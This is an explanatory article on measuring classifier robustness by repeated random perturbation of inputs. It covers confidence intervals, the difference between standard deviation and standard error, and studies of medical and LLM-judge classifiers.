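# Confidence intervals from repeated simulated perturbations as a measure of classifier robustness

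## What does a repeated perturbation test measure?

A repeated perturbation test measures how well a classifier keeps its accuracy when its input data contain errors. The tester adds random noise to the data, records the share of cases that the classifier still gets right, and repeats this many times with fresh noise. The tester usually reports the average accuracy at each of several noise levels, sometimes with a confidence interval.

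A classifier is a program that assigns each case to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "spam" or "not spam" for an email, or "tumour" or "healthy" for a tissue sample. Developers usually build one by machine learning, which means fitting it to a training set of cases whose classes they know. They then try it on a test set of cases whose classes they also know but did not use in the fitting. Accuracy is the share of test cases that the classifier gets right, and clean accuracy is its accuracy on unaltered test data.

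### A small example

Suppose a hospital has a classifier that labels blood samples "disease" or "no disease" from the concentrations of five substances. The test set has samples from 50 patients whose diagnoses the doctors know. Before any perturbation, the classifier labels 46 of the 50 correctly, so its clean accuracy is 92%.

Laboratory instruments are never exact, so the hospital perturbs the data to see how measurement error would affect that figure. A perturbation is a random change to the input data that imitates an error or variation that could occur in use. The tester adds a small random number to each of the 250 concentrations (50 patients times five substances). These numbers come from a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) centred on zero.

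The noise level, written *s*, sets the typical size of these numbers relative to the natural spread of each measurement among the patients. If the concentration of one substance has a standard deviation of 10 units, at *s* = 0.5 the noise has a standard deviation of 5 units, and about two thirds of the added numbers lie between −5 and +5. At *s* = 1.0 the noise has the same spread as the measurement itself.

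One fresh draw of all 250 random numbers, followed by one measurement of accuracy, is a repetition. The classifier itself stays as it was; only the test data change. With three noise levels and five repetitions at each, the hospital gets fifteen accuracies:

| Noise level | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Run 5 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *s* = 0.2 | 92% | 90% | 92% | 94% | 90% | 91.6% |
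| *s* = 0.5 | 86% | 90% | 84% | 88% | 82% | 86.0% |
| *s* = 1.0 | 78% | 70% | 74% | 80% | 72% | 74.8% |

Each of the 50 patients counts for two percentage points, so every accuracy is an even number. One run at *s* = 0.2 exceeded the clean accuracy. This can happen by chance when the noise moves a misclassified sample to the correct side of the classifier's dividing line.

The tester doesn't need to know how the classifier works inside, and only has to feed it data and read its labels. Levene and Harris (2026), in *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, also treat a trained network as a black box, but they study its mean squared error rather than its accuracy. For a given perturbation, their measure suggests an upper bound on that error that holds with high probability.

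### Robustness and clean accuracy

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) are preparing a standard on statistical tests of robustness for neural networks. The draft defines an AI system as robust if it can maintain its usual performance under "any circumstances" (ISO, 2025). ISO (2021) published the same definition in an earlier technical report, with a note that the circumstances can include hardware failure as well as changes in the data. The draft could still change, as ISO listed it as under development in mid-2026, with voting closed.

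No test can cover "any circumstances", so a tester has to choose some. The draft requires an organisation to document the domain in which it means to use the system and the unusual conditions that the assessment considers. ISO gives the example of a speech recogniser for German as spoken in Germany. Background chatter and a cheap microphone are difficulties within its domain, while Austrian German lies outside it. Measurement noise in the hospital's blood samples is also a difficulty within the domain. The 86.0% in the table is therefore evidence about robustness to one sort of noise at one strength. If all 50 test patients were adults, it isn't evidence about samples from a children's ward, for example.

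High clean accuracy does not establish that a classifier is robust. In the draft's sense, performance is how well a system does in typical conditions, and robustness concerns what happens to that performance when conditions become worse or stranger. A clean test set contains only typical conditions, and two classifiers that do equally well on it can differ in accuracy once the inputs are perturbed. *Framework for Testing Robustness of Machine Learning-Based Classifiers* (Chuah, Kruger and colleagues, 2022) reports two classifiers with the same clean accuracy of 93.8%, which averaged 94.4% and 91.1% under Gaussian noise at *s* = 1. Large image models also lose accuracy under noise. *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (2026) reports accuracies of 86.6% and 89.7% under Gaussian noise for two classifiers of food photographs, which are 5.4 and 4.4 percentage points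 below the clean figures.

Accuracy under noise is also easy to confuse with how often the classifier's predictions stay the same. *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms* (2026) distinguishes three quantities: accuracy on unperturbed data, accuracy on perturbed data, and the probability that a perturbation leaves the prediction unchanged. The hospital's first run at *s* = 0.5 can illustrate all three. Clean accuracy was 46 out of 50, or 92%. Suppose the noise made four correct labels wrong and one wrong label correct. Then 43 labels are correct, so accuracy under noise is 86%. Five labels changed, so 45 of the 50 predictions, or 90%, stayed the same.

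Stable predictions are useful only if most of them were right to begin with. A program that labels every blood sample "no disease" will never change its prediction under noise, but it will miss every patient who is ill. The 2026 paper makes the more general point that when a classifier's accuracy is below one half, making its predictions more stable lowers its accuracy under noise, because stability then preserves more errors than correct predictions. A repeated perturbation test of the kind in the table measures accuracy on perturbed data, which depends on both the classifier's original accuracy and its stability. Any report of the result should also include the clean accuracy, so that readers can tell whether perturbation lowered the accuracy or it was already low.

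### Averages from random draws

The five runs at *s* = 0.5 are a sample of the runs that the noise could produce. A sixth would use another 250 random numbers and might give an accuracy of 88% or 80%. The hospital wants to know the average accuracy over all possible draws of the noise, weighted by their probability. If *A* is the accuracy in one repetition, this average is the expected value *E*[*A*] at that noise level.

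We can calculate this average exactly for a very simple classifier, such as a single cut-off on a weighted sum of the five concentrations. There is usually no formula for a neural network or a random forest (a vote among many decision trees), because the boundary between the classes is too irregular and the calculation would have to account for it across every combination of errors in the five measurements.

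The way around this is to stop calculating and start sampling. Draw the noise, measure the accuracy, repeat *R* times, and take the plain average:

mean perturbed accuracy ≈ (*A*₁ + *A*₂ + … + *A*<sub>R</sub>) / *R*

This is the Monte Carlo method, which the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam thought of in 1946 while playing solitaire during his recovery from an illness. According to his recollections, reproduced in *The Monte Carlo Method* (Eckhardt, 1987), he wondered how often a game of Canfield would come out successfully. After spending a lot of time on the combinatorics, he asked himself whether it might be more practical to lay out the cards a hundred times and count the successes. He saw that the new electronic computers could treat physics problems in the same way, and took the idea to John von Neumann. One repetition of a perturbation test corresponds to one game of solitaire, as does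 the history of a single neutron in von Neumann's 1947 plan for simulating nuclear chain reactions.

The average of a finite number of trials only approximates the long-run average. Eckhardt notes that its uncertainty is proportional to the square root of *V*/*N*, where *V* is the variance of the individual results and *N* is the number of trials. Reducing the variance or running more trials therefore makes the estimate more precise. Small classifiers take little computer time, so Chuah and colleagues were able to run 1,000 repetitions at each noise level.

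### Standard deviation, standard error and confidence interval

The five accuracies at *s* = 0.5 were 86, 90, 84, 88 and 82. Their mean is 86, and they differ from it by 0, +4, −2, +2 and −4 points. The squares of these differences add up to 40, and dividing by four (one less than the number of results) gives a variance of 10. The square root of the variance, about 3.2 points, is the between-run standard deviation, which describes how far a typical run lies from the mean.

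The standard error, by contrast, describes how far the mean of five runs is likely to lie from the long-run mean. It is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of runs, which here is 3.2/√5, or about 1.4 points. It is smaller than the standard deviation because high and low runs partly cancel in the average.

Habibzadeh (2025), in *On Using Standard Deviation or Standard Error of the Mean*, checked this rule with a simulation. The example was a study of fasting blood sugar in 36 people, with a mean of 106 and a standard deviation of 30 milligrams per decilitre. The rule gives a standard error of 30/√36 = 5. Habibzadeh then simulated 10,000 such studies, each with 36 new people, and the standard deviation of their means was 5.01.

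People often confuse the two quantities. *Common misconceptions about data analysis and statistics* lists this mistake and points out that with large samples the standard error is tiny even when the values vary a lot. In a perturbation test, the tester can make the sample of runs as large as they like. With 500 repetitions instead of five, the hospital's standard error would fall to about 0.14 points, but single runs would still vary by the same 3.2 points.

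A confidence interval turns the standard error into a range. For five results the usual 95% interval extends about 2.8 standard errors either side of the mean, which here gives 82.1% to 89.9%. (With many results the multiplier is close to 2.)

The "95%" is the success rate of the method over many uses. If 1,000 testers each ran five repetitions of their own at *s* = 0.5, on the same classifier and the same 50 patients, and each calculated an interval, about 950 of the intervals would contain the long-run mean, provided that the assumptions behind the calculation hold. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) explains that the 95% is not the probability that one particular interval is right. The range from 82.1% to 89.9% either contains the long-run mean or does not, and the hospital cannot tell which. To say "there is a 95% probability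 that the mean lies in this range" also requires a prior distribution, which sets out how plausible the different values were before the test.

A 95% confidence interval also does not have a 95% chance of containing the next tester's mean. Greenland and colleagues calculate that if two independent studies have normally distributed estimates with equal standard errors, the first study's 95% interval has an 83% chance of containing the second study's estimate. The chance is lower than 95% because both estimates contain error and the interval accounts for only one of the errors.

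*Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviews 55 studies of how people read statistical results. In one study, 562 Dutch students and researchers judged six false statements about a confidence interval, and only about 2% marked all six as false. More experienced respondents did no better. One of the statements was that "we can be 95% confident" that the true mean lies in the interval, a wording that Habibzadeh and many textbooks also use. Statisticians still disagree about whether it is wrong or only imprecise. A safer reading is that, given the assumptions, values between 82.1% and 89.9% fit the five results reasonably well, and values outside that range fit them less well.

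### Three questions about one interval

Someone who sees "86.0%, 95% confidence interval 82.1% to 89.9%" in a report may want to know any of three things, and the same interval cannot describe all three.

The interval measures how precisely the runs estimate the mean. More repetitions make it narrower, and with enough of them the tester can know the mean for these 50 patients and this kind of noise almost exactly.

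The standard deviation, or the list of results, shows how much accuracy varies from one run to the next. Two of the hospital's five runs, the 90% and the 82%, fall outside the confidence interval. This is not an error, because the interval is a range for the mean, and single runs vary more than means do. Extra repetitions give a better estimate of the variation between runs but don't reduce it.

The interval doesn't measure how well the classifier will do on new patients, which is probably what the hospital cares about most. All five runs used the same 50 blood samples with different noise added. Another 50 patients might include more borderline cases, or fewer, and the mean at *s* = 0.5 could then be several points lower or higher. More repetitions wouldn't solve this, because even the 50,000 predictions from a thousand runs would cover only the same 50 people.

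## How is the simulation run, and what have studies found with it?

The hospital's test used one kind of noise at three levels, with five repetitions at each. Published tests follow the same procedure, sometimes with hundreds of repetitions. They differ in the kind of noise they add, the point at which they add it, and whether they retrain the classifier each time. Two tests with the same stated noise level can therefore measure different things.

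### The procedure

1. Choose a noise model, which is a rule for turning random numbers into changes in the data. It should imitate an error that could occur in use.
2. Set the noise levels, from zero (the clean data) up to the worst conditions of interest.
3. At the first level, draw a fresh set of random numbers.
4. Apply them to the test data and, in some designs, to the training data as well.
5. Run the classifier on the perturbed test data and record its accuracy. If the training data changed too, train the classifier again before scoring it.
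6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until there are *R* accuracies at this level.
7. Calculate their mean, their between-run standard deviation and a confidence interval. Then go to the next level and start again from step 3.

Testers often plot the mean accuracies as a curve. Many also fix the random number generator's seed (its starting value) so that others can reproduce the same draws.

### Replacement noise and Gaussian noise

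In their 2022 study, Chuah and colleagues used two noise models to imitate errors in mass spectrometry, a technique for measuring the molecules in a sample. Replacement noise imitated random errors, which arise when faulty spikes in the signal produce a wrong reading. Gaussian noise imitated systematic errors, which come from gradual drift in the instrument or differences between batches of samples.

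Replacement noise replaces a share *p* of each feature's values with random ones (a feature is a measured quantity, such as the concentration of one substance). For each feature, the algorithm calculates the mean and standard deviation over all *N* samples, picks *p* × *N* values at random, and replaces each with a draw from a Gaussian distribution with that mean and standard deviation. With the hospital's 50 patients and *p* = 0.2, it would replace 10 values for each of the five substances, usually in a different set of patients for each substance. The new values look plausible but contain no information about the patient. At *p* = 1, the whole table is noise, and no classifier can do better than guessing.

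Gaussian noise is the kind that the hospital added to every value:

*x*′ = *x* + *e*, where *e* has mean 0 and standard deviation *s* × *σ*

Here *σ* is the standard deviation of the feature. Equal values of *p* and *s* don't mean equal damage. Values with Gaussian noise at *s* = 1 still have a correlation of about 0.71 with the originals, while replaced values have a correlation of zero.

A concentration can't be negative, so Chuah and colleagues set any corrupted value below zero to zero. This clipping raises low readings on average, which matters if low readings separate the classes. For example, if a substance has a true concentration of 2 units and the noise has a standard deviation of 5, the noisy values would average 2 without clipping but about 3.2 with it, because clipping limits the negative errors but not the positive ones.

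Gaussian noise also imitates systematic error only loosely, because drift tends to move many readings in the same direction, whereas separate random errors partly cancel across features and patients. A peer reviewer asked Chuah and colleagues why they had considered only these two noise types. In the published paper, they recommend further research on which noise suits which field.

### Severity, share and realistic levels

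Levene and Harris varied both the size of the noise and the share of the data it affected. They perturbed each numeric value with probability 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, and raised the noise size from 0 to 1 standard deviation in steps of 0.01. They rounded the result where a feature takes only whole numbers, and left categories such as gender alone because changing one would make the record describe a different person. Their results show that a noise size is incomplete without the share of data affected. For a breast cancer classifier, their upper bound on the error reached twice the clean error at a noise size of 0.61 when a quarter of the values were noisy, and at 0.30 when all of them were.

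Neither number shows whether the noise is realistic. One remedy is to measure the errors first. *Development of a blood-based extracellular vesicle classifier* describes a test for early pancreatic cancer that uses seven biomarkers. The developers measured how much repeated readings of each biomarker varied and used that variation to create 100 perturbed test sets. Sensitivity (the share of cancer patients whom the test detects) averaged 92.7% and ranged from 89.6% to 96.0%. A laboratory with the same equipment can apply such a result directly, without having to find out whether real errors are as large as an assumed value such as *s* = 0.5.

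Measurement error may also reduce accuracy less than natural variation does. *Evaluating the Managerial Feasibility of an AI-Based Tooth-Percussion Signal Screening Concept* reports on a classifier that detects dental caries from simulated tooth-tapping signals. Tripling the measurement noise lowered mean accuracy from 97.7% to 96.7%. Doubling the variation between teeth, from ±5% to ±10%, lowered it to 91.6%, and the two changes together lowered it to 90.3%. Each figure is an average of only five runs, but the drop from natural variation is several times the between-run standard deviation, which stayed below 1.6 percentage points.

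### Frozen and retrained designs

In a frozen design, the tester trains the classifier once and perturbs only the test data. This measures how a finished classifier's accuracy changes when its inputs get worse. The hospital's test and Levene and Harris's test both used this design.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Communication-aware dynamic graph learning for V2X misbehavior detection*, used a frozen design to test a detector of false messages between vehicles. The detector's accuracy on clean data averaged 96.4% over ten training runs. For the noise test, they scored one trained model on repeated noise draws. Its accuracy was 82.1% with Gaussian noise of 0.2 standard deviations. They note that the standard deviations from this test describe variation between noise draws, not between training runs.

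In a retrained design, the tester also perturbs the training data and retrains the classifier at each repetition. The result then describes a learning method, with its settings and choice of features, rather than any single classifier it produces. It shows what would have happened if the developers had worked with data this noisy from the start. *Computational Strategy for Analyzing Effective Properties of Random Composites* gives a small example. The researchers added noise of 5% of a standard deviation to every feature of a classifier for composite materials and retrained it, and its accuracy varied by less than one percentage point.

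The two designs can give different results for the same noise. Retraining can improve the classifier, because the learning method can give less weight to features that have become unreliable, but training on noisy examples can also make it worse. A hospital that has already bought a classifier needs the frozen result, since it will not retrain the product each time an instrument drifts. The retrained result is more useful to a developer who is still choosing a method and expects noisy training data.

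### The point where noise enters

Most classifiers of numerical data work on standardised features. To standardise a feature, the developer subtracts its mean *μ* and divides by its standard deviation *σ*, so that every feature ends up on the same scale. The tester can add noise before or after this step. If *μ* and *σ* are fixed numbers from the clean training data, the order makes no difference:

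(*x* + *sσZ* − *μ*) / *σ* = (*x* − *μ*) / *σ* + *sZ*

where *Z* is a random draw with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The order does matter if the tester recalculates *μ* and *σ* from the noisy data. Noise at *s* = 1 raises a feature's standard deviation by a factor of about 1.41, so dividing by the new figure shrinks the real differences between patients along with the noise. A frozen classifier would then apply its old cut-offs to compressed data. Clipping at zero also has to come before standardisation, because afterwards zero means "average" and no longer "none".

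Chuah and colleagues corrupted the data before standardising them, whereas Zhang and colleagues added noise later, to summary statistics that the detector had already computed from the vehicles' messages. They point out that this does not reproduce how an error in a raw sensor reading would spread through the earlier stages of the system. A faulty speed sensor could therefore do more or less damage than their result for corrupted statistics suggests.

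### The same draws for every classifier

A tester can compare two classifiers more precisely by giving both the same noisy data than by drawing noise separately for each, because the effect of a harsh draw lowers both accuracies and partly cancels in the difference. Suppose each classifier's accuracy has a between-run standard deviation of 3.2 points, as the hospital's did at *s* = 0.5. With separate draws, the difference in accuracy has a standard deviation of about 4.5 points. With shared draws and a correlation of 0.8 between the accuracies, it is about 2 points. The tester would need five times as many repetitions to get the same precision from separate draws.

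*Self-Supervised Stacked Masked Denoising Autoencoder (S2MDAE) for Brain MRI Denoising* uses shared draws to compare a classifier trained with noise and a version trained without it. Both were tested on identical corrupted brain scans, with five noise draws at each level. At a noise level of 0.05, the classifier trained with noise kept 72.9% of its clean accuracy and the other kept 63.7%. The order was reversed at 0.10, so a test at a single level could have favoured either one. From 0.20, both did similarly badly.

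### The 2022 study of six classifiers

Doctors diagnose autism by observing behaviour. Chuah and colleagues studied classifiers that might one day support the diagnosis with a blood test. Their data came from 159 children aged 3 to 10, 83 with an autism diagnosis and 76 typically developing. For each child, the data set has 24 measurements, which are metabolites (products of cell metabolism) or ratios between them.

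They built six classifiers with common methods: linear discriminant analysis (LDA), a support vector machine (SVM), a random forest, partial least squares-discriminant analysis (PLS-DA), logistic regression and a multilayer perceptron (a small neural network). Each classifier used only five metabolites, because a sixth did not significantly improve accuracy and made overfitting (learning quirks of the training cases that don't recur in new ones) more likely. To choose the five, they tried all 42,504 possible combinations with each method. They favoured combinations that did well in leave-one-out cross-validation, which means training on all the children but one, testing on that child, and repeating this for every child.

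They also judged the chosen metabolites before adding any noise. This "factor analysis" is a series of filters:

- They recalculated a significance test for each metabolite many times, leaving out one or two children each time. They dropped the metabolite if more than 10% of the results were not significant. (They call this percentage the false discovery rate, a term that usually means something else in statistics.)
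- They grouped metabolites that carried similar information and kept three from each tight group.
- They fitted a logistic regression to the rest and removed those with little influence on its output.

Eleven of the 24 metabolites passed. LDA, logistic regression and the neural network used only metabolites that passed. SVM and PLS-DA each used five metabolites, four of which passed, and the random forest used two that passed. Chuah and colleagues therefore expected the random forest to be the most sensitive to noise.

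In this retrained design, the researchers corrupted the whole data set 1,000 times at each noise level, with 11 levels of *p* and 11 of *s*, both from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. Each time, they trained the classifier on the same 70% of the children and measured its accuracy on the other 30%. With six classifiers and ten non-zero levels of each noise type, this comes to 120,000 rounds of training. In a separate test without noise, they randomly divided the children into new training and test sets 1,000 times.

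The table gives the published results. The variances are calculated with accuracy as a fraction between 0 and 1, so a variance of 0.0001 corresponds to a standard deviation of one percentage point.

| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Mean at *p* = 1 | Variance at *p* = 1 | Mean at *s* = 1 | Variance at *s* = 1 | Mean over random splits | Variance over random splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
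| LDA | 93.8% | 50.4% | 0.00488 | 94.4% | 0.000178 | 96.4% | 0.000140 |
| SVM | 93.8% | 50.6% | 0.00430 | 93.8% | 0.000135 | 95.4% | 0.000193 |
| Random forest | 91.7% | 50.4% | 0.00499 | 84.7% | 0.00267 | 92.0% | 0.000371 |
| PLS-DA | 93.8% | 50.5% | 0.00491 | 91.1% | 0.00218 | 96.3% | 0.000143 |
| Logistic regression | 95.8% | 50.6% | 0.00479 | 95.4% | 0.000338 | 96.0% | 0.000133 |
| Neural network | 95.8% | 50.3% | 0.00517 | 95.1% | 0.000365 | 95.2% | 0.000313 |

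The accuracies before any noise was added are consistent with a test set of 48 children, of whom each classifier classified 44, 45 or 46 correctly. The best classifier therefore got two more children right than the worst.

Replacement noise reduced the accuracy of all six classifiers in much the same way, roughly linearly from above 90% to about 50%.

With Gaussian noise at *s* = 1, four of the classifiers stayed within a percentage point of their clean accuracy, while PLS-DA lost 2.7 points and the random forest lost 7.0. These last two classifiers' accuracies also varied more from run to run, with standard deviations of about 4.7 and 5.2 points, compared with less than 2 for the others.

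The factor analysis had correctly picked out the random forest, but this is weaker evidence for the method than it looks, because the only classifier with mostly unlisted metabolites was also the only forest. It had just 16 trees, to save computing time. Chuah and colleagues say that single decision trees tend to overfit noise and that forests normally have enough trees to counter this. The poor result could come from the metabolites, the small number of trees or both.

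PLS-DA's results are harder to explain with the factor analysis. PLS-DA used the same five metabolites as SVM, which lost no accuracy under Gaussian noise, so the choice of metabolites can't explain the difference between them. Another reviewer of Chuah and colleagues' paper asked why PLS-DA did so much worse than LDA under Gaussian noise but not under replacement noise. The explanation in the paper is that PLS-DA compares a score with a fixed threshold, and strong noise often pushes cases across it, especially above *s* = 0.4. This explanation is incomplete, because LDA also compares a score with a threshold.

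Retraining the classifiers also shows how their weights change. Under replacement noise, the weights of the metabolites started far apart and moved closer together as each metabolite became less informative. Under Gaussian noise, the average weights hardly changed. This fits the small losses of accuracy, because a classifier with nearly the same weights will give most patients the same label.

The random splits show how much accuracy depends on which children are in the test set. PLS-DA averaged 96.3% over the splits, 2.5 points above its clean accuracy on the fixed split. This difference is almost as large as the accuracy it lost under the strongest Gaussian noise. The random forest again had the lowest average, with accuracies between 77.1% and 100%.

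The variances reported for the splits may be unreliable. The paper's text gives the random forest a "12.5% accuracy variance", but the table gives 0.000371. The table's figure corresponds to a standard deviation of 1.9 percentage points, which would put the lowest accuracy almost eight standard deviations below the mean. That is possible but unlikely.

Hahn Research Group's *Robustness of Machine Learning-based Classifiers for Disease Diagnostics*, which summarizes an earlier version with five classifiers, gives the aim as judging robustness "without recomputing the classifier itself". The factor analysis does this, but the noise simulation retrains the classifier every time, so its results describe six training procedures on one data set. Chuah and colleagues similarly say that the random forest they built was less robust than the other classifiers, but that this does not make random forests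 a worse method in general. They add that the framework is less informative for neural networks, which have no clear weight for each feature, and that it does not apply directly to images.

### The 2024 study of medical images

Chuah's doctoral thesis, *Development and application of robustness evaluation techniques for ai/ml models* (2024), follows the blood-test project with one on medical images. *Towards the Generation of Medical Imaging Classifiers Robust to Common Perturbations* (Chuah, Yan and colleagues, 2024) reports the full results of the imaging simulation, which had a frozen design.

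The main data set had 5,856 chest X-rays of children aged 1 to 5, with or without pneumonia, shrunk to 28 × 28 pixels. The test set contained 624 of these images. The researchers used an automatic search program to design ten neural networks, so that the results would not depend on a single design. They then perturbed the test images in five ways: Gaussian noise, higher contrast, rotation, tilt and blur.

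They varied the share of test images affected by each perturbation, from 20% to 100%, but kept its severity fixed. The Gaussian noise, for example, always had a standard deviation of 0.08 on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. For each perturbation and share, they created 200 test sets, each with a new random selection of images to perturb, and averaged the error rate (the share of images the network gets wrong). Contrast and blur have no random element in this set-up, so when all the images were blurred, the 200 test sets were identical and repeating the test added no information.

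The networks had an average error rate of 15.3% on clean images, and it rose as more images were rotated, tilted or blurred. The rate was still below 20%, which the researchers treat as acceptable, when a fifth of the images were affected, but it was high when 60% or more were. Gaussian noise raised the error rate less, and higher contrast hardly raised it. The amount a perturbation changed the images poorly predicted how many errors it caused. Blur caused far more errors than higher contrast, even though blurred images were more similar to the originals, scoring 0.827 on a standard index where 1 means identical, compared with 0.632 for high-contrast images.

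The researchers also trained new versions of each network with some perturbed images in the training set. With 20% of the training images perturbed, the networks did about as well on clean images as before, and for rotation, tilt and blur they did much better on images perturbed in the same way. This is direct evidence that retraining a classifier on perturbed data can give a more favourable result than testing a frozen one.

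In a harder test, each test image had a 50% chance of receiving each of the five perturbations, so some images had all five and some had none. Networks trained on a mixture of perturbed images had an error rate 9.9 percentage points lower on the X-rays than networks trained without this mixture. On a second data set, of 779 breast ultrasound images, the reduction was 5.2 points.

Chuah and colleagues used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test to check that such gains were not due to chance. The test ranks the ten differences (one for each network design) by size and calculates how often such a one-sided result would occur if every difference were equally likely to be a gain or a loss. The *p*-value (unrelated to the noise level *p*) was 0.000977 for the X-rays and 0.00684 for the ultrasound images. For the single perturbations, it was 0.0186 for Gaussian noise, 0.0420 for contrast, and 0.000977 for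 rotation, tilt and blur.

Ten differences can be gains or losses in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways, so the smallest p-value the test can give for ten networks is 1/1,024, or 0.000977, which means that all ten improved. The ultrasound p-value is 7/1,024, which means that one or two networks got slightly worse. The sample size is the number of networks, so creating 2,000 perturbed test sets instead of 200 would not increase it.

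Chuah and colleagues write that the procedure can indicate which classifiers are likely to be robust and give "a liberal estimation of how robust the classifier can be". That estimate is probably too favourable, because real images have sources of noise that the simulation left out, and their severity varies. The researchers say a classifier still needs validation on new clinical data.

### Language models as judges

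Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can also work as classifiers. Companies use them as "judges" to label data or grade the output of other systems, often with few human labels to check the results against. In *Noise-Response Calibration*, Khomiakov and Frellsen (2026) propose testing such a judge with repeated perturbations before anyone relies on it.

Their test runs five repetitions at each of several noise levels, from mild to strong. For tables of numbers, they add Gaussian noise and give its strength as a signal-to-noise ratio, where 20 decibels corresponds to *s* = 0.1 and 0 decibels to *s* = 1. The noise is either independent for each feature or correlated across features in the same way as the features themselves. For text, the program picks words at random and deletes them, swaps neighbouring letters, or inserts typing errors.

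Khomiakov and Frellsen then fit a straight line to all the accuracies:

accuracy = *β*₀ + *β*₁ × noise level + random error

A task counts as "sensitive" if the slope *β*₁ is negative and statistically significant at the 5% level. The design is frozen because the model's weights stay fixed, but an LLM can give different answers to the same question, so differences between repetitions include the model's own randomness as well as the noise.

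The test used GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, with 20 solved examples for each task. All four text data sets were sensitive. From no noise to the maximum, the fitted line fell by 21 percentage points for film reviews from the website IMDB and by between 37 and 42 points for the other three. For data in tables, only 49 of 138 classification tasks and 5 of 21 tasks that required predicting a number were sensitive.

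Khomiakov and Frellsen treat a flat line as a warning, although it would be good news for the hospital. If accuracy stays the same while the data deteriorate, the judge may be ignoring the data and relying on a shortcut, or on a well-known data set it memorized in training. To check this, they compared accuracy on clean data between the sensitive tasks and the others. The medians were 69.1% and 61.8%, respectively. The 95% confidence interval for the difference, −3.6 to +18.6 points, includes zero, so the study does not establish that insensitive tasks have lower accuracy.

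A flat line can also have more ordinary explanations. A judge that is close to guessing has little accuracy to lose. The researchers perturbed only numeric features and showed the model at most ten of them. Only one of the 17 classification tasks with more than 50 features was sensitive, compared with 23 of the 48 with ten or fewer. Some of the sensitive labels may also be due to chance. At the 5% level, about seven of the 138 tasks would pass the sensitivity test for each kind of noise even if noise had no effect, and 17 of the 49 sensitive tasks passed for only one kind. Khomiakov and Frellsen acknowledge that their results depend on the noise they chose and on a single main model.

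### Repetitions and intervals in other recent work

Many other studies repeat their perturbations, but the number of repetitions varies widely. *Multimodal fusion of liquid biopsy and CT enhances differential diagnosis*, on early lung cancer, averages 100 noise draws at each level. *An Improved Classification Method Using a New Generalized Base Belief Function* uses three draws, averages them within each of 15 test groups, and reports the standard deviation across the groups. That standard deviation therefore mainly reflects differences between groups of test cases rather than between noise draws.

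Studies that publish 95% confidence intervals also differ in what they repeat. In *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness* (2026), each of the ten runs uses a newly trained network and a newly perturbed data set, so the interval covers the combined variation from training and noise. *A computational model of the cerebellar granular layer calibrated to experimental data* describes a simulated brain circuit in which a random 20% of the input fibres are reset for each pattern while keeping average activity constant. The researchers trained the classifier with six different seeds, which changed both the patterns and the circuit's wiring, and calculated their intervals from the six results.

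Zhang and colleagues also calculated a confidence interval, for a comparison of their detector with a simpler one over ten training runs on clean data. The average gain was 0.61 percentage points, with an interval from 0.19 to 1.04. This is evidence that the gain does not depend on a lucky training run, but they did not calculate an interval for their noise test, so it does not show whether the gain persists under noise.

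Tests of LLMs often perturb the wording of a question and then use the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by drawing many new samples from the existing results. To compare accuracy across several wordings of the same questions, *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) resamples the questions 1,000 times. It states that the intervals do not cover other models, data sets or families of prompts. *Brittlebench* (2026) resamples six benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) 10,000 times. It found that changes to individual words consistently lowered performance, while paraphrasing did little harm to most models. Its intervals show how much these results depend on the choice of benchmarks. They do not separately measure how much the results could change with another random set of word changes to the same questions.

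## How is the interval calculated, and how many repetitions are enough?

The calculation requires only the accuracies from the repetitions at one noise level. For the same between-run standard deviation, an interval from five repetitions is about twenty times as wide as one from 1,000.

### The formulas

If *A*₁ to *A*<sub>R</sub> are the accuracies from *R* repetitions, the steps are:

- mean: *m* = Σ*A*ᵢ / *R*
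- between-run standard deviation: SD = √( Σ(*A*ᵢ − *m*)² / (*R* − 1) )
- standard error: SE = SD / √*R*
- 95% confidence interval: *m* ± *t* × SE

The multiplier *t* comes from Student's t distribution. It is 2.78 for five repetitions, 2.26 for ten, 2.05 for 30, 1.98 for 100 and 1.96 for 1,000. It is larger for fewer repetitions because a standard deviation calculated from a few runs is a rough estimate. The simpler normal interval always uses 1.96, which makes almost no difference above 100 repetitions. With five repetitions, however, a 95% normal interval would contain the long-run mean only about 88% of the time.

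The result is a Monte Carlo interval, which reflects only the uncertainty from using a finite number of repetitions. In *Using simulation studies to evaluate statistical methods*, Morris, White and Crowther (2019) call the standard error used to calculate it the Monte Carlo standard error. They reviewed 100 simulation studies from one volume of a statistics journal and found that 93 did not mention this standard error.

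Chuah and colleagues published means and variances for their six classifiers, but no confidence intervals. The intervals below are new calculations from their figures for linear discriminant analysis (LDA), with *R* = 1,000:

| | All values replaced (*p* = 1) | Gaussian noise (*s* = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean accuracy | 50.4% | 94.4% |
| Variance | 0.00488 | 0.000178 |
| SD (square root of the variance) | 6.99 points | 1.33 points |
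| SE (SD / √1,000) | 0.221 points | 0.042 points |
| Half-width (1.96 × SE) | ±0.43 points | ±0.08 points |

The interval is about five times narrower under Gaussian noise because the accuracies varied about five times less from run to run. It is so narrow that rounding matters, because the published mean is given to one decimal place and could be off by up to 0.05 points.

### Means, single runs and tolerance limits

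Two other calculations from the same runs estimate how badly the classifier could perform on a single noisy batch of data, which a confidence interval for the mean does not measure.

| Interval | What it is for | LDA at *p* = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence interval for the mean | Average accuracy over many noise draws | 50.0% to 50.8% |
| Range for single runs | Accuracy to expect in one run | 36.7% to 64.1% |
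| One-sided tolerance limit (95%/95%) | An accuracy that at least 95% of runs reach, stated with 95% confidence | About 38% |

The range for single runs is *m* ± 1.96 × SD, without dividing by √*R*. With few repetitions, the range must also allow for uncertainty in the mean, so it becomes *m* ± *t* × SD × √(1 + 1/*R*). For the hospital's five runs at *s* = 0.5, this gives 76.4% to 95.6%, compared with 82.1% to 89.9% for the mean.

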